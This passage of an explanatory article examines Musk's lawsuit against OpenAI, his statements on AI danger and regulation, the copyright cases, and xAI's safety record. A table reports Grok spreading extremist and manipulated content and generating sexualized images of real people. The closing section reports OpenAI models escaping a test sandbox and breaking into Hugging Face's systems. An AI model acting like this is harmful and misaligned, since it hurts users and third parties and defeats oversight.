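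In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, rather than turning the charity itself into a business as Musk implied. That control allowed the nonprofit's board, which held no shares, to fire Altman 12 days before the interview. Musk's complaint still has some force, because employees and investors undid the decision so quickly that the nonprofit's control seemed weaker in practice than on paper.

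US law lets a charity own a business, as a museum may own a gift shop, but restricts using the charity's assets for private gain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI as a charity, let a further restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after negotiating conditions, but Musk wanted a court to decide whether OpenAI had acted legally.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, three months after the interview. He withdrew that case in June and filed a federal one on 5 August. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed some claims against Microsoft in January 2026 but sent the core of the case to trial, according to Law360.

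The jury in Oakland heard two main claims, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by using the $38 million he gave for a charitable purpose to build a business worth over $800 billion. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept gains that were not fairly theirs. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk also wanted Altman off the board and the company's for-profit status removed, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

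Molo returned to the museum comparison in court, where he said the gift shop had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. He also had Brockman's private journal from the early years, in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI. They said that when they refused, he stopped funding it, tried to fold it into Tesla and left, and that he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had his own competing company. Musk said he left because his cofounders would not give him a fair share of the for-profit. In both accounts, he was willing to see a for-profit OpenAI and fell out with his cofounders over his place in it. This does not excuse any misuse of his donations, but it makes his puzzlement on Sorkin's stage hard to take at face value.

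The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The second argument used Musk's own reason for founding OpenAI to defend the restructuring he was complaining about.

### Why the date of his knowledge decided the case

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. For breach of charitable trust it was three years, so Musk needed the wrong to have occurred, or to have first become reasonably apparent to him, after 5 August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI argued that he had known the essentials for years. These are the main dates:

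| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Cofounders discuss a for-profit; Musk's direct donations stop |
| 2018 | Musk leaves the board; Altman sends him plans to raise billions through a for-profit |
| 2019 | OpenAI sets up the for-profit |
| September 2020 | Musk posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **5 August 2021** | **The three-year period begins** |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion |
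| 29 November 2023 | Musk asks at DealBook whether the change is legal |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit |

The jury heard testimony about the 2018 plans, according to Al Jazeera's *Musk vs Altman*. The plans hurt Musk's case because they gave him notice of a very large for-profit six years before he sued. His September 2020 post also suggests he had early notice. Musk did have an argument, because knowing that a charity has a business arm is different from knowing that the business has taken it over. Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case over the deadline for suing, treating it as a question of fact for the jury.

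On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, which also defeated the claim against Microsoft. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding and dismissed the case the same day.

The two sides immediately disagreed about what the verdict meant. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Savitt was partly right, since the jurors had to judge what happened and when, and they rejected Musk's timeline. But he overstated the verdict. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never considered whether anyone had breached a charitable trust, so the court did not answer the question about legality that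 Musk had put to Sorkin.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the outcome sets a precedent for looting charities. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. To Vima's *OpenAI Defeats Musk in Lawsuit, Clearing IPO Path* reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because substantial evidence supported the finding. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, so Musk's better hope is to show that the judge misapplied the law on deadlines. Even if he won, he would probably get only another chance to argue the merits.

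In March 2027 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear a separate claim by X and Musk's AI company that OpenAI conspired with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms.

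## AI danger, regulation and Musk's own AI company

After Musk guessed that OpenAI had found something dangerous, Sorkin asked how Musk's own AI work compared with OpenAI's and Google's. Musk said AI put him in "somewhat of a quandary" and explained why he had stayed out of it for so long, but he did not make the comparison.

### The double-edged sword and the genie

Musk had thought since college that AI could change the world, but he called it a "double-edged sword" and was unsure whether it would do more good or harm. He saw sustainable energy and settling other planets as "single-edged good". He compared AI to a magic genie that people may think they want, but said that once it is out of the bottle "it's hard to say what happens". He thought the genie was already "poking its head out".

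Six months earlier he had expressed the same view to CNBC (2023), saying that AI would probably make life much better but that there was some chance, which he hoped was small, that it would destroy humanity. That chance is a sensible reason for caution, because nobody could undo extinction. His claim to have "held off on doing anything on AI" is harder to accept, because he had helped to found OpenAI and had told CNBC that Tesla's "real world AI" was far ahead of everyone else's.

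Musk said he used to lose sleep over AI. Then he asked himself whether he would still choose to be alive now if he knew annihilation was certain. He decided he probably would, because it would be the most interesting time to live, and this "fatalistic resignation" helped him sleep.

That attitude should not guide the owner of an AI company, though it may be a good way to cope with something you can't influence. The owner's decisions change the odds for everyone else, including people who would not want to be alive to see annihilation, however interesting it might be. Musk himself moved straight from resignation to asking what to do about the danger, and his answer was regulation.

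### More dangerous than nuclear bombs

Musk argued that governments oversee whatever endangers the public, such as cars, aircraft and rockets. He considered AI more dangerous than nuclear bombs, which people are not allowed to build in their backyards, so he thought there should be "some kind of regulation with AI".

Musk could argue for regulating AI without comparing it to nuclear bombs. Governments regulate cars, so anyone who thinks AI is at least as dangerous as a car should accept some oversight. The bomb comparison adds a claim about how bad AI could get, which is much harder to support. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and their effects are well understood, while the worst dangers of AI are forecasts. Musk could reply that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and a hostile superintelligence might not. But then the comparison depends on how likely a hostile superintelligence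 is, and he gave no figure for that on stage.

The nuclear analogy is also a poor guide to how AI should be regulated. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. Training a leading AI model takes scarce chips, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it. Musk had joked minutes earlier that "our digital god" was just numbers in a file. AI also has many peaceful uses, so testing before release, as with cars and aircraft, suits it better. Governments forbid private companies from owning nuclear bombs even if they would follow safety rules, so the same treatment for AI would have required Musk to close xAI.

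### Musk's claim to be the reason for AI rules

Musk told Sorkin that he had been "banging the drum the hardest" about AI danger and that he was "the single biggest reason" for the new regulatory efforts.

Musk was early to warn about AI. In 2014 he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate it before something went wrong. In March 2023 he and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did. Musk told CNBC he had known the letter would be "futile" but signed it to put his recommendation on record.

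Musk also attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement acknowledging that they needed to cooperate to prevent "catastrophic harm" from AI. After they signed, Musk told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that regulation would annoy developers but that "having a referee is a good thing", Fortune reported.

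The timing of the main rules counts against his claim. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. According to Business Insider, Musk said he had warned Chinese leaders on a trip that May that a "digital superintelligence" could take control from the Communist Party. He thought the warning "did resonate", but the draft was already out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern and many researchers and executives, including Altman, had called for rules. Musk contributed by helping to make the danger a familiar subject, but there is little reason to think he was the biggest cause of the rules.

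### Why Musk builds AI

Sorkin said that Musk usually pushes back on regulators, and asked why he wanted them for AI when "now you own one of these businesses". Musk treated this as a criticism of his record. He said his companies complied with perhaps 100 million regulations and disobeyed about five, and called himself "incredibly rule-following". He did not explain on stage why he should be building AI when he was so worried about it.

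In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would start a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT. He said it would be a "third option" beside Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft, and "might be the best path to safety", according to TechCentral. When he launched the company as xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would "grow an AI in a good way", NBC San Diego reported. Two days later, he said that xAI's purpose was to "understand the universe" (Dang and Hu, 2023, *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla*).

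Musk's theory of safety was that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity", because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. But an AI could be curious about people and still harm them, just as scientists find mice interesting and still dissect them. In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). People are interested in chimpanzees, but they have still cleared most of the forest outside the reserves.

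The other half of the theory, truth-seeking, is more promising. Musk told Isaacson that training an AI to accept contradictions could drive it mad, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after receiving conflicting orders. People can also correct an AI more easily if it honestly reports what it is doing. But an AI that is right about everything could still be indifferent to what happens to anyone.

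Musk may also have supported the pause letter out of self-interest. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter came out, and a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have helped a latecomer catch up. This is not strong evidence of bad faith, since he expected no pause and had been calling for regulation for years. But people who read the letter the day it came out did not know he had just set up a competitor.

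In August 2026, just after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, Musk told Cursor's employees that his AI business had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He also said that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Pearl (2026) noted in *Not 'Used to Losing'* that this account comes from five unnamed insiders.

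Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control the technology, it makes no difference who builds it first. But its builders could still influence how it turns out, just as parents influence what kind of adults their children become, even though they lose control of them. According to Hong (2026), in *'It will inherit your thoughts'*, Musk used this comparison at a SpaceX staff meeting earlier that month, telling employees that they would be Grok's "parents" because the company would train it on their work. The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September* reports that he presented this as a safety argument.

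Musk's reasoning is coherent only if one also assumes that an AI's early training will still shape it once it is far cleverer than its makers, and that his company would do this training better than its rivals. But Musk had also founded OpenAI for the sake of safety, and former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic. He told The Economist in July 2026 that these steps had sped up AI, "which wasn't really my intention". A new company that is behind and wants to be first would also have to speed up AI.

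### Copyright and "digital God"

Sorkin suggested that everything people had posted on X gave xAI an advantage. Musk agreed, saying that data was probably "more valuable than gold" and that X might be the best single source of it. xAI had planned from the start to train on public posts, as Tuoi Tre News reported in July 2023. But in April 2023, Musk had accused Microsoft of training illegally on Twitter's data and threatened to sue.

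Sorkin then said that AI companies denied training on copyrighted work. Musk called this "a huge lie" and said that all of them obviously trained on it. He was right about the training, but Sorkin had misstated the companies' position. OpenAI usually argued that the training was legal. It told Britain's House of Lords, in evidence published in January 2024, that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible".

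People also paste whole articles into X, a few paragraphs at a time. When Sorkin asked what the owners of that work should think, Musk said he didn't know. He added that by the time the courts decided the lawsuits, "we'll have digital God," so he would ask it.

The first important decisions took about 19 months. Most depended on fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission, especially if the result serves a new purpose and does not replace the original in the market.

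- **Authors against Anthropic.** In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.
- **Authors against Meta.** Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta because the authors had not shown that its AI harmed the market for their books. He added that in many cases such training would be illegal.
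- **The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft.** Sorkin's employer sued four weeks after the interview. Judge Sidney Stein let its main claims go ahead in spring 2025. In January 2026 he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations as evidence.

Musk was therefore wrong about the Anthropic case, which ended long before anything he would call digital God existed. The magazine that Ingham writes for reported in July 2026 that the publisher of Harry Potter would get £14 million from Anthropic. Musk was closer to right about the Times case, in which the two sides were still fighting over evidence after two years. His own company now has a stake in how such cases are decided, because the journalist John Carreyrou and other authors sued xAI and five other AI companies in December 2025.

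### xAI's record on safety

Since the interview, Musk has supported some laws on catastrophic risk. In August 2024 he backed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk's support for the bill is the best evidence that his call for regulation was sincere, because it would have covered xAI and because OpenAI opposed it.

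xAI has resisted rules about openness and data. In July 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and said that parts of the code and the AI Act were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". That December it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets. Musk also spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Musk need not have wanted that, but it did not put him off.

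xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 that applied only to future models. It missed its own three-month deadline for a revision, which came out that August. One of the revised policy's conditions for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI stays honest under pressure. The published number lets outsiders check, but it is a very low bar for a company devoted to truth. xAI had also released Grok 4 six weeks earlier without the safety report that leading labs usually publish, which Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called "completely irresponsible".

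The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter and once received $10 million from Musk, gave xAI a D for safety in July 2025 and again in December. The best grade, Anthropic's, was a C+. When Reuters asked about the December grades, xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automatic response.

Grok has also misbehaved in public several times.

| When | What Grok did | How xAI or Musk responded |
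|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction |
| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | xAI blamed an unauthorized change, published Grok's instructions and promised closer monitoring |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" and blamed a faulty update |
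| December 2025 to January 2026 | Made sexualized images of real people, including children, at users' request | xAI restricted the tool; Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors |

If xAI's explanations of the first two incidents are true, one employee could change, without any review, what Grok told millions of people. xAI said that in the third incident the update had made Grok echo extremist posts on X, which suggests that the data Musk valued above gold also has drawbacks. The images led to an EU investigation, as Pearl noted.

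### The Economist interview

In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. His "philosophical conclusion" was to "look on the bright side". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said this choice "conveniently serves his own interests".

Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he used to give a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. The summary published with the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says he stood by that range, but in the transcript he says only that the risk is "not zero". When she asked again, he talked about the eventual death of the universe. He had also said "not zero" to CNBC in 2023. The phrase could describe a chance of one in a million or one in five, so although his tone has clearly become more cheerful, it's hard to tell whether his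 estimate has changed.

He was more definite about control, and thought it unlikely that people would still be in charge in ten years, because AI would surpass human intelligence by more than people surpass chimpanzees. He could see no way to stop AI, and sometimes thought that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely result was abundance for all. Three years earlier he had said that he would pause it if he could. He seemed to shift again in September, about a month after telling Cursor's staff that they had to get there first. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

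Musk later proposed that leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. Each would also give its rivals a week or two to examine a new model before release, and they would report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. Governments would step in only if a company failed to fix a problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported that Musk doubted officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe. He now wanted competitors to "keep each other honest", whereas at DealBook he had wanted government oversight of the kind that covers cars and rockets.

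Rivals have the expertise and a motive to look hard for faults. But they could also exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or go easy on each other so that everyone's models get through. A review just before release may also come too late. The day after Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

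Musk said the reviews should start "immediately", and that he would talk to Altman if he had to. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchanged information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which did not include xAI, but they did not show each other unreleased models.
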